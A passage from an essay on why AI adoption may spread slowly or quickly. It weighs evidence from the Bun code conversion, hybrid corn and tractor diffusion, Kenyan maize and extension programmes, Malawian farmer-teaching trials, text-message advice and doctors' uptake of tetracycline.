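Technical work would have been a much larger share of Bun's conversion. Sumner merged the new code into the main version on 14 May 2026, but he was not yet confident enough to release it. His team put it through 11 rounds of security review, with Claude's help, and kept fixing faults. Anthropic's own Claude Code switched to the new Bun on 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". On 19 July, the developer and blogger Willison (2026) found that the latest full release was still the old version. That was 66 days after the merge, six times as long as the conversion had taken.

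Suppose a conversion by hand had taken a year, plus the same 66 days of checking. The project would have shrunk from 431 days to 77. The technical work would have gone 33 times faster, but the whole project less than six times faster. Even an instant conversion would have made the project only 6.5 times faster. For a much larger speedup, Bun's team would have had to trust the result sooner.

The same reasoning applies to scarce advisers. In the earlier calculation, advisers whose number doubled every year took about eight years to reach every American firm. If AI did nine tenths of each adviser's work, each adviser could help ten times as many firms, and the advisers would reach them all during the fifth year. The country would need 96,000 advisers at the peak instead of 768,000. This gain depends on the remaining tenth of the work not growing, and that work would include the meetings where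 a nervous owner decides whether to go ahead.

Amodei said that many large companies found Claude Code so productive that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process. This suggests that firms decide faster when a product is good enough, which is evidence against a fixed human pace of adoption. Companies cannot take such shortcuts with drug trials, however. Amodei also noted that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio persists in some remote places 50 years after there was a vaccine. He does not expect most uses of AI to be as hard to spread.

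### If diffusion is slow, is AI still normal?

oliviahelens disputes some of the evidence for slow diffusion. She thinks that social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off in years, are better comparisons for AI than personal computers. She also argues that electricity is the wrong precedent, because every earlier technology helped people to think or act, whereas AI can do the thinking itself.

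Her main objection, however, would stand even if diffusion were slow. She writes that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion" and are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. She attributes slow adoption to institutions and argues that AI could change human life more than earlier technologies did, because a change that takes 50 years can still be the largest in history. This is a fair point about the word "normal", but she concedes most of what matters for the speed of AI's economic effects.

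Sarma and colleagues doubt that current data can settle how fast AI would spread once it could do most jobs. Both sides expect slow gains today, and nobody has yet seen how systems far more capable than today's would cope with the barriers. But people could test part of the argument now by recording, for each project, how long the technical work took and how long the firm then waited before relying on the result. If AI is removing its own barriers, both times should get shorter.

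## The view that weak returns, not missing advice, explain slow adoption

Both views so far assume that most firms would gain from AI if they could get it working. Many economists doubt this is true of late adopters of any technology. As in the probit model, a firm that holds back may have correctly judged that the technology would not be profitable. An adviser would do little for such a firm, which needs the technology to become better or cheaper.

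Most of the classic evidence comes from farming, where governments kept yearly records and researchers can measure the gains in bushels.

### Hybrid corn in the United States

Hybrid corn seed, made by crossing selected lines of corn, yielded about 15 to 20% more than the older seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, tried to explain why Iowa farmers had switched to it years before farmers in Alabama. He used US Department of Agriculture estimates of the share of corn land planted with hybrids each year to fit a logistic curve for each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Each curve summarized adoption with three numbers: the ceiling, which is the share at which adoption levels off, the date when hybrids reached 10% of that ceiling, and the growth rate r.

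| State | Reached 10% of ceiling | Growth rate r (per year) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn land) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 10.2 | 65% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 7.4 | 90% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |

Suppliers mostly determined when farmers in a region began planting hybrid corn. A hybrid bred for Iowa often failed further south, where the growing season was longer, so breeders had to produce new ones for each region. Griliches called hybrid corn an invention of "a method of inventing". Seed companies went first to districts where corn covered much of the farmland, because the market there was larger and selling cost less. Public research stations in the South produced little of importance until the mid-1940s, and some states used their police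 powers to keep out large out-of-state seed companies. An Alabama farmer who still planted the old seed in 1940 could not yet buy a good hybrid for his fields.

Once good seed was on sale, it spread fastest where it was most profitable. A 20% gain is worth 12 bushels an acre on land that yields 60 bushels, but only 4 on land that yields 20. Griliches therefore measured profitability by the yield before hybrids and by how many acres of corn the average farm grew. These two measures explained about two thirds of the differences in speed between states. By his estimates, hybrids spread about 58% faster where the earlier yield was twice as high, and about 23% faster where farms grew twice as many acres of corn. They also explained about 70% of the differences in ceilings between states, though he could explain much less of the variation between districts.

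Griliches thought that profit sped up adoption partly by making the gain easier to see. A farmer can notice a neighbour's extra 12 bushels an acre after a season or two, while an extra 2 could be due to the weather. So even in the economists' best-known study, farmers had to learn that the new seed was better.

Griliches's evidence has gaps. The department had told its state statisticians to adjust doubtful figures with a growth curve, which may have made the curves fit better than they should. Griliches read the department's correspondence and judged the effect small. More seriously, he had no data on extension agents or seed advertising, and companies sent salesmen where profits were highest. In the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, salesmen who visited each farmer sold almost 90% of the seed. In the South, where farms were small and isolated, companies sold almost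 all of it through shops. Farmers with the most to gain also got the most visits from salesmen, so the salesmen may explain some of the fast adoption that Griliches attributed to profit.

The ceilings on adoption also rose. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches expected hybrid corn's share in the South to settle at 70 to 80%, though he warned that better hybrids could raise the figure. When Dixon revisited the question with newer data in *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (1980), nearly all American corn was hybrid. While a technology is still improving, the share of potential users who would profit from it today is a poor guide to the share who will eventually use it.

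### Tractors and horses

The slow spread of tractors is harder for the economists to explain by weak returns, because farmers seemed to be passing up an obvious gain. One historian estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one. Mid-size tractors also cost about the same in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s, yet adoption took off only after 1940.

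Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that two other things had changed, tractor quality and farm wages. Using the prices and features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955, they estimate that the quality of the average tractor more than doubled. Farm wages halved in the early 1930s and then doubled during the 1940s. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so rising wages made them more expensive to keep.

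To test this, they built a model in which farmers know everything about tractors, can rent any machine and always choose the cheapest way to work the land. They put in the actual prices, wages and interest rates, and calculated how many tractors such farmers would use each year from 1910 to 1960. The result closely followed the real S-shaped curve. When they held wages at their 1910 level, the model produced about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s. When they held tractor quality at its 1910 level, the model produced far too few, especially after 1940.

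The model also shows why rapid improvement can delay adoption. Suppose a tractor costs $1,000, loses 10% of its value each year through wear, and the interest rate is 5%. Leaving out fuel and repairs, using it for a year costs

1,000 − 900/1.05 ≈ $143.

Now suppose that next year's tractors will do the same work for 20% less. The used tractor will then sell for only $720, and the year's use costs

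1,000 − 720/1.05 ≈ $314.

This year's tractor hasn't changed, but the cost of buying now has more than doubled, so a farmer who would gain only modestly from it is better off waiting.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's settings to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, so only the years between test it. Horses also disappeared faster in the model after 1940 than they did in reality. The model shows that perfectly informed farmers could have adopted tractors this slowly, but a model with poorly informed farmers might produce the same result. Manuelli and Seshadri also take the improvement in tractors as given, although manufacturers may have improved them slowly because they had few customers to learn from.

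Daniel Gross, who also worked on the AT&T study, gives a simpler reason for part of the delay in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (2017). He shows that early tractors could do far fewer of a farm's jobs than later ones. A farmer who bought one would still have needed horses for the other jobs.

### Hybrid maize in Kenya

In Kenya, field trials found that hybrid maize and fertiliser raised yields by 40 to 100%, yet many farmers used neither. The usual explanations were poor information or lack of credit. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2009, published in *Econometrica* in 2011), Suri proposed that the average gain hid large differences between farmers.

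She surveyed about 1,200 households between 1997 and 2004. The overall share planting hybrids barely changed, but about 30% of households switched into or out of hybrids across three of the surveys. Comparing users with non-users suggested a gain of 54 to 100%, partly because better farmers were more likely to choose hybrids. Comparing each household with itself over time cut the gain to about 9%, but that figure relies on the households that switched.

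Suri's own method allowed both a farmer's general skill and the gain from hybrids to differ between households. She compared the yields of households that always planted hybrids, never planted them, started planting them or stopped, and used the results to estimate what the households that never planted hybrids would have gained from them.

Households that switched back and forth gained almost nothing from hybrids, which explains why they dropped them so readily. Those that always planted hybrids gained substantially. The largest estimated gain, about 150%, was for a small group that never planted them and tended to live far from shops selling seed and fertiliser. The seed sold for the same price everywhere in Kenya, so dealers could not charge more in remote places and had no reason to supply them. Suri concludes that, given the cost of getting the seed, it was reasonable for these households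 to keep planting the old varieties.

She found little sign that farmers lacked information. About 90% of households had used hybrids at some time, first doing so 19 years earlier on average. Only about 0.3% of those planting traditional varieties said they were experimenting. Credit did not seem to be the main problem either. In 2004, 41% of households had sought a loan and most of these had received one, although some who needed credit may not have asked.

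The 150% figure is the least certain, because Suri inferred it from other farmers' harvests. Her results were also more stable when she left out two districts with very high adult mortality. *Maize Hybrid Change on Household Farms in Kenya*, a later study of survey data, found adoption rising, which makes it harder to treat the flat share in Suri's surveys as permanent.

High returns are not always enough for adoption, either. Suri describes a trial in western Kenya by the economists Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, in which fertiliser returned 100 to 162% on average. Farmers used about 17% more of it when they could commit to buying it at harvest, roughly the same effect as halving the price. These farmers needed help setting money aside, not lessons or a better product.

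### Salesmen and neighbours in Iowa

Sociologists had studied hybrid corn before Griliches did. In 1942, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, Bryce Ryan sent his assistant Neal Gross to interview 300 farmers around two small Iowa towns, Scranton and Grand Junction. Their study, published in 1943, found that most farmers had first heard of hybrid seed from salesmen, but that it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. According to *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, a report from Iowa's extension service, more people hear of new farming ideas from mass media such as newspapers and radio than from any other source, but salesmen matter when the idea is a product for sale.

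In a later bulletin, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross reported that some Iowa farmers started using the seed ten years or more before others.

Some of the later adopters may have been waiting for better seed. Griliches notes that Pioneer, the first company to sell only hybrid seed, did not distribute a hybrid that lasted more than a few years until 1931. Iowa's research station first released its own hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933. A farmer who heard about hybrids in 1927 and adopted them in 1934 may have had no good product to buy for most of that time.

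Farmers who adopted hybrid corn almost never planted all their corn land with it at first. They tried a few acres and planted more in later years. Some of the evidence that persuaded them therefore came from their own fields, and salesmen and neighbours could not have supplied it.

In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, the economist Richard Sutch argues that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage in 1936 and that early adoption owed more to promotion by seed companies and the Department of Agriculture. Wallace, who then ran the department, had founded the seed company Pioneer and still had a financial interest in it. Sutch attributes later adoption to droughts. If he is right, promoters persuaded some farmers to adopt hybrids before the returns justified it, so an adviser's success in spreading a technology does not prove that the technology pays.

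### How both sides can be right

Griliches and the sociologists disagreed for years, but they were largely explaining different things. Griliches compared regions, where the gain from hybrids differed greatly, while Ryan and Gross compared farmers around the same two towns, who had similar soil, weather and prices. When farmers all stand to gain about the same amount, profit cannot explain why one adopts ten years before another, so differences in contacts and character will seem to explain nearly everything.

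Griliches accepted that such differences help show which farmer will be first or last, but he thought they mostly cancelled out across whole regions. Adding an index of living standards to his comparison of states did not help predict how fast hybrids spread. He admitted that "poor people" and "poor corn" were hard to tell apart in the United States because they were usually found in the same places. His best evidence against poverty as the explanation came from the western edge of the Corn Belt, in states such as North Dakota. Farmers there were not especially poor, but dry land and uncertain yields made hybrids a bad buy on many fields.

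Iowa reached 10% of its eventual level of adoption about 12 years before Alabama, and the first and last farmers to adopt within Iowa could be ten years apart. Forecasters estimating how soon half a country will use a technology should look first at how much it pays in each place. When deciding whom to train, it also helps to know whose example the neighbours will follow.

The two explanations also overlap, because learning about a technology and making it work is part of the cost of adopting it, and an adviser who cuts that cost raises the return. Suri's remote farmers needed a supplier, but a salesman who brought seed to their door would have been an intermediary, as an adviser is.

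### Better models or more advisers?

Whether better AI or more advice would speed adoption depends on what is holding firms back. Suppose a letting agency would save £6,000 a year with an AI tool that costs £8,000 a year. No adviser can make that worthwhile, but if the price falls to £4,000, the agency gains £2,000 a year. Another agency would save £20,000 a year with the same tool but doesn't know how to connect it to its records. The lower price raises its possible gain from £12,000 to £16,000, but it still can't use the tool until someone connects the records.

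Better and cheaper models will speed up adoption without anyone organising it if most firms are like the first agency. If most are like the second, better models will help only if they can also do the connecting, as people who expect rapid diffusion say they will.

If weak returns are what hold AI back, a good enough model could spread quickly after years of little adoption. Iowa's farmers went from 10% to 90% hybrid corn in about four years because the gain was large and good seed was available to buy.

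The farm studies also suggest why better models might not help at once. Like tractor buyers, firms may wait if they expect something better soon. An AI subscription is easy to cancel, but a firm that spends £50,000 fitting its files to this year's model loses most of that money if next year's model can read them as they are. Like southern farmers in 1940, some firms may also be waiting for a version that suits them. Any dentist can use a general chatbot, but there may be no tool that works with their booking and billing system.

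Suri's results suggest that the average gain among firms already using AI is a poor guide to what other firms would gain, because current users are not a random sample. Some non-users would gain almost nothing. Others might gain more than any current user but face high setup costs, for example because their records are on paper. General advice would be wasted on the first group, but practical help could be worth a great deal to the second.

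### Where the three views part

Five questions separate the three views.

| Question | Organisations and advisers set the pace | AI spreads far faster than earlier technologies | Weak returns explain slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do advisers raise adoption? | Yes, by a lot, and the effect lasts | Yes at first, but less with each generation of models | Very little, unless they also lower the cost or raise the gain |
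| Does what they teach spread unaided? | Slowly, because each organisation has to work out its own changes | Quickly, because suppliers can build it into the software | Yes, as far as firms that would gain, and then it stops |
| Are advisers scarce now? | Yes, and small firms wait longest | Perhaps for a short time | No, because few firms would gain enough to pay for one |
| Can AI do their work? | Only the technical part | Most of it, and soon | Possibly, but it matters only if it makes AI cheaper to adopt |
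| Is use deepening as fast as it is widening? | No, depth trails by years | Yes, or it soon will be | Only in the tasks where AI pays, with many firms trying it and stopping |

Higher adoption of a new seed among trained farmers is evidence against the returns view only if the training provided nothing but knowledge. Many programmes also hand out free seed, subsidies or loans, which make the technology more profitable. High fees for advisers are also ambiguous, since they may show that firms value the help, or only that a few large firms with a great deal to gain are bidding for the same people.

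## What agricultural extension achieved

Governments have paid people to advise farmers for more than a century, so farming has the longest record of how advisers affect the adoption of new technology. By the early 2000s the world had nearly a million extension workers, more than 90% of them in developing countries, according to Anderson and Feder's 2004 review, *Agricultural Extension*. Some programmes brought good returns, while others had no effect that researchers could find.

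### From county agents to training-and-visit

The United States created a national extension service through the Smith-Lever Act of 1914. Federal, state and county governments shared the cost, and the state agricultural colleges ran the work. County agents held demonstrations on local farms and could take puzzling crop diseases to the college's scientists. Most developing countries lack this link between agents and scientists. Their extension services and research institutes are separate and compete for money, and their scientists win recognition from other scientists, so the scientists have little reason to work on the problems that agents bring them.

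Most developing countries set up formal extension programmes after the Second World War. *The Economic Impact of Agricultural Extension* (Birkhaeuser, Evenson and Feder, 1989) describes field staff who often had little technical training, almost no farming experience and no reliable transport. Many agents also handed out supplies and arranged credit, which left less time for teaching.

The World Bank's remedy was the training-and-visit system, which it promoted in more than 70 countries between 1975 and 1995. Agents followed a two-week timetable, visiting each village on set days to meet a few *contact farmers*, whom the service expected to teach their neighbours. Each fortnight, specialists trained the agents in the main advice for the next two weeks and dealt with problems that farmers had raised. Agents gave up most other duties, and supervisors could easily check whether they had visited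 on the right day.

The system could cover a whole country only if contact farmers did much of the teaching. The World Bank's *Agricultural Extension* (1999), a summary of the Bank's own evaluation, reports that agents in Kenya were meant to see 10 to 15% of farmers every two weeks. Each contact farmer therefore had to pass the messages on to six to nine others.

Even with this saving, the system cost 25 to 40% more than the ones it replaced, because it needed more staff. The timetable was also hard to keep. Agents often had nothing new to teach, and farmers did not want such frequent visits. When the World Bank stopped paying, governments cut extension budgets to their earlier levels, and in most countries the new system collapsed.

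### Why public extension underperforms

Anderson and Feder describe eight weaknesses that public extension services tend to share, several of which make the others worse. The most basic is scale. Farmers in poor countries are numerous, work small plots and live far apart, so an agent can talk to only a few of them. Agents tend to choose richer farmers with more land, who can offer a gift in return and are likely to get good results. Poorer neighbours are then less inclined to copy these farmers, because their own farms are so different.

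An agent's effect is also hard to measure, because a harvest depends on weather, prices and credit as well as advice. Managers therefore count visits and spending, which are easy to record. Farmers can judge the advice better than anyone, but they usually have no say in what happens to the agent. An agent who does the job badly may face no consequences, and some agents spend their time selling farm supplies on commission.

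Politicians have little reason to protect such a service, because nobody can point to the extra maize that came from good advice the way a minister can point to a new irrigation canal. When money is short, salaries take up most of the budget and less is left for fuel and vehicles, so agents stay on the payroll but stop visiting farms. Governments also give them other work, such as collecting statistics and processing loans, because supervisors can easily see whether that work is done.

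The same uncertainty can keep a poor programme funded. International agencies financed some $10 billion of public extension over five decades, and Anderson and Feder suggest that the agencies continued partly because nobody could easily prove that a finished project had failed.

Even an excellent agent can do little if farmers cannot buy what the agent recommends. Seed may arrive late, roads may be too poor to get the crop to market, or the government may hold food prices so low that a bigger harvest is hardly worth the effort.

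Extension usually achieves most early in a technology's spread, when the gap between what farmers know and what they could use is widest. Suppose an agent visits ten randomly chosen farmers each season in a village of 100. If only five farmers have heard of a new seed, nearly every visit will teach a farmer about it. Once 80 have heard of it, about two visits in ten will. Extension becomes valuable again when a new and more demanding technology arrives. This may be why Kenya's service, which dated from the early 1900s, had its one notable success in spreading hybrid maize in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

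Evaluations can therefore have different results and all be correct. A study in the Indian state of Haryana found that training-and-visit had raised yields three years after it began. Studies in Pakistan and Kenya that covered longer periods found no significant effect.

### The returns that vanished in Kenya

Economists have often reported high returns to extension. Anderson and Feder cite an analysis of 289 studies of farm research and extension, in which the median return on extension spending was 58% a year. Birkhaeuser and his co-authors had earlier reviewed 47 studies from 17 countries, most of which found a benefit. But they warned that many of these studies could have overstated the benefit, because agents and good farmers tend to seek each other out.

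Farmers sharing what they learn biases the results in the opposite direction. If a farmer learns something from an agent and tells a neighbour, both harvests may rise. A researcher who compares the two farmers may find no difference and conclude that the agent achieved nothing. Comparing whole districts solves this problem but creates another, because governments may send more agents to districts with better soil.

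This last problem proved serious in Kenya, where the World Bank introduced the training-and-visit system in 1982 and supported it until 1998. Using a 1990 survey of farm households, Bindlish and Evenson estimated that the returns were very high. Their result circulated widely while donors and charities were criticising the system.

Two World Bank researchers, Gautam and Anderson, reanalyzed the same data in *Reconsidering the evidence on returns to T&V extension in Kenya* (1999). Correcting several errors in how the earlier study had processed and measured the data weakened its result, and the positive return disappeared once they also allowed for differences between regions.

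Suppose, for example, that highland farmers harvest 20 bags of maize each and have four agents per thousand households, while lowland farmers harvest 10 bags and have two agents. Across the country, each extra agent per thousand households seems to add five bags per farmer. But if farmers who see more of the agents harvest no more than others in their region, the difference probably comes from the land. Allowing for regions means comparing farmers only with others in the same region.

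That correction can also remove a real benefit. If agents had raised harvests equally across the highlands, a comparison within the highlands would miss the gain. Gautam and Anderson could not determine what caused the regional differences. They concluded that the data did not support a positive return and that the system might have had no effect, but they did not claim that it had none.

The World Bank's evaluators then collected better evidence by returning to households surveyed in 1982 and 1990. The full evaluation, *Agricultural Extension* (Gautam 2000), found no significant effect on farmers' productivity and could not establish a positive return. Gautam thought that the first project had probably helped in its early years but that the benefit did not last.

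The new survey found that little of the plan had been carried out. Only 7% of contact farmers, and 2% of all farmers, met an agent in their own or a neighbour's field at least once a month. When a suspension of World Bank payments seriously disrupted fieldwork for almost all of 1996, 60% of contact farmers and 88% of other farmers noticed no change in the service.

Farmers who knew about a recommended practice had usually adopted it, and the share was over 80% even for the most complex practice. The evaluators concluded that lack of information was the main barrier. This is open to doubt because people remember practices that they use, and a farmer with no use for a practice may never have bothered to learn about it. The adoption rate among farmers who knew about a practice may therefore be a poor guide to how many would adopt it if an agent told everyone.

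The evaluators had a good explanation for why the agents taught so little. Farmers wanted advice on complicated practices, but the agents mostly brought simple messages about maize, and these spread from farmer to farmer anyway. The service was paying for frequent visits to deliver messages that a radio programme could have covered. Farmers were willing to pay something for advice, though much less than it cost the government, and they wanted far fewer visits.

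### Do trained farmers teach their neighbours?

Training-and-visit depended on contact farmers passing on what they learned. In one Indian area that used the system, 44% of contact farmers named extension staff as their main source of farming information, compared with 13% of other farmers. The other farmers may still benefit if contact farmers teach them well. Since about 2009, researchers have tested this with randomised trials.

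*Seeing is believing?* (Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu, 2017) reports a randomized trial in Mozambique. Every village already had contact farmers and the same extension service. In randomly chosen villages, the contact farmers also attended a three-day central course on a new technology. Many more of them then adopted it, which suggests that information had been getting lost between extension agents and contact farmers. But their example had little effect on other farmers in the village.

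In *Social Learning and Communication*, BenYishay and Mobarak (2014) studied whether teachers in Malawi needed an incentive to teach farmers. More than half the country's extension agent posts were vacant, and each agent in the trial was responsible for 2,450 households on average. The trial covered 168 villages in eight districts and promoted composting and pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water instead of on the usual ridges.

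BenYishay and Mobarak randomly chose who would teach in each village. Some villages were taught by the government agent, some by one "lead farmer", who was better educated and had more land, and some by five "peer farmers", whom the village regarded as ordinary. Another 48 villages got no teacher. In half of the villages with a teacher, the teachers could earn a reward if enough villagers learned the technique in the first year and used it in the second. Agents could win a bicycle, lead farmers a large bag of fertiliser and peer farmers a package of legume seeds. The rewards were worth about $80 per village in total.

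After two years, about 1% of farmers in the villages without a teacher said they used pit planting. The table shows how many percentage points higher the figure was in the villages with a teacher.

| Teacher | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Government agent | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| One lead farmer | About 0 | 6.3 |
| Five peer farmers | 1.7 | 10.2 |

J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary from a network of researchers who run such trials, reports a larger gain of 14 points for the rewarded peer farmers. For composting, it reports a gain of 39 points for the rewarded peer farmers and 13 points for rewarded agents.

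Peer farmers who were offered no reward made little effort to learn the techniques themselves. Those offered a reward scored about twice as well on a test as similar untrained farmers, and J-PAL reports that rewards raised the share who held at least one demonstration or training session from 39% to 81%. Lead farmers knew more people, and their neighbours trusted them more, but villagers were most easily persuaded by people whose farms resembled their own.

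This trial is unusually good evidence that knowledge was part of what held farmers back. The rewards went to the teachers, while the neighbours got no free seed or money, so pit planting did not become more profitable for them. *Incentivizing Social Learning for the Diffusion of Sustainable Agriculture* describes a trial in which payments depended on how many recommended practices appeared on the land of trained farmers' neighbours. Adoption rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, but this result is less clear because the payments also made the practices more worthwhile.

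In Malawi, even where peer farmers taught pit planting and were rewarded with seeds, almost nine in ten farmers had not tried it after two years. Some of those who had tried it may have dug a few pits to help a neighbour earn the seeds.

*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports a later trial in 200 Malawian villages that compared ways of choosing which farmers to train. Researchers asked villagers whom they talked to about farming and used the answers to map each village's social network. Agents then trained two farmers in every village. In 50 villages the agents chose the farmers as usual. In the others a computer model chose them, using different assumptions about how information spreads.

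If people will adopt after hearing from one neighbour, it is usually best to train one well-connected farmer and another who knows people at the edge of the village. If they need to hear from two, it is better to train two well-connected farmers with many friends in common. In villages with such a pair, 18% of households knew both trained farmers, compared with 6% where one of the two was at the edge. A cheaper method chose farmers based only on where people lived.

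| How the two farmers were chosen | Villages where anyone else adopted by year 3 | Other farmers using pits in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent, as usual | 54% | 7.5% |
| Two well-connected farmers | 85% | 11% |
| One well-connected, one at the edge | 73% | 8% |
| By where they lived | 73% | 9% |

The technique failed to spread in nearly half the villages where agents chose in the usual way. Beaman and colleagues think it would probably never take off there. The differences in the last column could be due to chance, so the trial is stronger evidence that good choices help a technique get started than that they make it common.

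The results of the two Malawian trials seem to conflict, since one favoured ordinary farmers as teachers and the other favoured well-connected ones. The number of teachers may explain the difference. If each teacher knows a random tenth of the village, only 1% of villagers know both teachers when there are two, but about 8% know at least two when there are five. Training five ordinary farmers could therefore have some of the same effect as training two well-connected ones, without a map of everyone's friendships, which Beaman and colleagues admit is too expensive for normal use.

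Lack of knowledge was only one obstacle to adoption. Pit planting raised yields by 44% for the trained farmers who used it, but only 30% of trained farmers did so in the first year, even when offered a gift worth $8. The pits take a lot of digging, especially at first, and suit some land better than others. Weak returns may therefore explain why many farmers who heard about pits did not use them.

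All three trials are evidence against the idea that farming knowledge spreads unaided once a few people have it. According to CDEP's *Barriers to Social Learning Among Smallholder Farms* (2022), a Columbia University project summary, other researchers have found farmers who knew little about how their neighbours farmed. Iowa's farmers did learn about hybrid corn from each other, but it grew in the same rows as the old seed, and neighbours could see the result from the road.

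### Advice by telephone

If sending agents to farms costs too much, phone calls or text messages might do part of their job. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, tested a telephone service for cotton growers in Gujarat, India. Nationally, fewer than 6% of farmers reported getting any information from public extension. The service, Avaaj Otalo, let farmers record questions for free and receive recorded answers from an agronomist. It also sent weekly messages about the weather and pests.

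The trial covered 1,200 households in 40 villages for two years. A third got the phone service, a third got the service and a yearly in-person session, and a third got neither. Nearly 90% of the households with access called the line, and on average they spent almost seven hours using the service. They relied less on pesticide dealers, who earn commission on what they sell, and spent more on seed and irrigation.

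It is less clear that they farmed better. Farmers with access used somewhat more of the inputs that the service recommended for cotton, but the effect was small. It could have been chance once Cole and Fernando allowed for having tested many outcomes, a few of which would look significant by luck. They found no systematic gain in yields or profits. In a 2016 draft, *'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice*, they had reported that yields rose by 28% for cumin and by 8.6% for one group of cotton growers, and that every dollar spent returned $10. As in Kenya, further work did not support the very high return first reported.

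Farmers were willing to pay about $2 for nine months of the service, which cost $7 to provide. But much of that cost does not rise with the number of users. A similar service for almost 600,000 farmers in another Indian state costs about $2 a farmer each year, according to an estimate from an organisation that Cole co-founded, so a large service might pay for itself.

Text messages cost even less. In *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*, Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2025) combined six trials with 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda between 2015 and 2019. The messages encouraged farmers to try agricultural lime, which reduces soil acidity, and, in four trials, fertilisers that few of them used. The researchers measured purchases using sales records and the discount coupons farmers used in local shops, rather than farmers' own reports.

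Receiving the messages multiplied the odds of following the advice by 1.22. If 10% of farmers would have bought lime anyway, the messages would raise that share to about 12%. On average, the messages persuaded roughly two more farmers in every hundred.

Small trials would usually miss an effect of this size. A trial needs about 3,800 farmers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12% at the usual significance level. With 400 in each group, as in Gujarat, the chance is about 15%. Some of the six trials found a significant effect and others did not, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Earlier researchers who called the evidence on phone advice "mixed" may have been seeing the same small benefit in trials of different sizes.

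The messages seem to have worked partly as reminders. Farmers who received them were more likely to know what lime was for, but the effect on purchases faded after one season unless the messages continued. That effect did not clearly depend on how much farmers already knew. Adding a call from a staff member or more detailed advice based on local soil tests made no detectable difference.

A text cost less than a third of a US cent in Kenya, so sending ten to each farmer costs about three cents, or $1.50 for each additional farmer who follows the advice. Fabregas and colleagues estimate that a large programme would return $46 for every dollar spent. They did not measure harvests. They combined the extra purchases with other researchers' estimates of how lime and fertiliser affect yields, and they left out most of the fixed costs. Kremer sits on the board of an organisation that runs such services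 and helped to pay for the study. Sending the messages would be worthwhile even if the true return were a tenth as large, but they are unlikely to transform farming.

### What carries over to AI

Extension's record is poor partly for reasons that have little to do with advice. A farmer who decides to try fertiliser needs a shop that stocks it, a road to the shop and, as the trial of harvest-time fertiliser sales in western Kenya showed, money at the right time of year. An accountancy firm that decides to try AI can usually subscribe the same day. Advisers to such firms may therefore achieve more than extension agents did with the same effort.

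In other ways, AI advisers have a harder job. Every farmer in a Malawian village can dig the same kind of pit, but a firm has to work out which of its own routines to change. Firms also compete, so an estate agent who shows a rival how to use AI may lose customers, while a farmer who helps a neighbour grow more maize loses almost nothing, because one more good harvest barely affects the price. Knowledge of AI probably spreads between firms mainly when staff change jobs, or when suppliers build a successful method into their software.

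The trials with contact farmers are a closer guide to what happens within a firm. A manager who sends one bookkeeper on an AI course and expects the rest of the office to learn from that person is relying on the same step that failed in Mozambique. The Malawian results suggest giving the bookkeeper time to teach others, or credit for doing so, and training at least two people who work with the same colleagues. Unlike an extension agent, though, a manager can tell people to use the new system.

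Consultants have a stronger reason than public agents to do good work, because the client can stop paying them. Anderson and Feder expect farmers who pay for advice to get better advice, since they choose the subject and can see whether it helped. They also expect poorer farmers to buy less of it. The same pattern in AI would leave out the smallest firms, even if the consultants were good. Advisers who work for an AI supplier, like the pesticide dealers in Gujarat, benefit when the customer buys more, whether or not the customer needs it.

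Extension's early advantage may last longer with AI than it did with seed, because each new generation of models can do things its users have not yet tried. A farmer who has learned to plant a hybrid has little left to learn about it. Advisers will still be wasted on simple lessons, as they were in Kenya. Staff can learn from a colleague or a short video how to ask a chatbot for a summary. Advisers are more useful for decisions such as which insurance claims a firm should let AI settle without human review.

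The Kenyan dispute is also a reason to be cautious about claims that AI consultants bring high returns, because the firms that hire them probably include many software companies and banks that would gain more from AI than builders and cafés with or without a consultant. Firms may also overstate their use of AI when asked. In East Africa, the text messages seemed to have a larger effect on lime use when farmers reported it themselves than when researchers counted purchases, and some farmers in one of the trials named shops that had not stocked any lime.

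## What outreach and extension achieved in health care

Doctors are more like the people who will decide whether to use AI than farmers are. They have long training, can usually prescribe or buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, and have to reorganise their offices to use some new products. They also get a lot of advice from drug companies, universities and governments.

### Who persuaded the doctors?

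In the mid-1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They asked doctors to name up to three colleagues they discussed their work with and up to three they went to for advice. Prescription records showed when each of 125 general practitioners first used the drug. Doctors seemed to start sooner if their colleagues were already prescribing it. Their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became standard evidence that new products spread because professionals copy each other.

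Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, examined the drug companies' marketing in the same months. Lederle launched tetracycline in November 1953, and one of its salesmen said of the doctors, "We swamped them". The company budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. It also placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and sent salesmen to practically every doctor.

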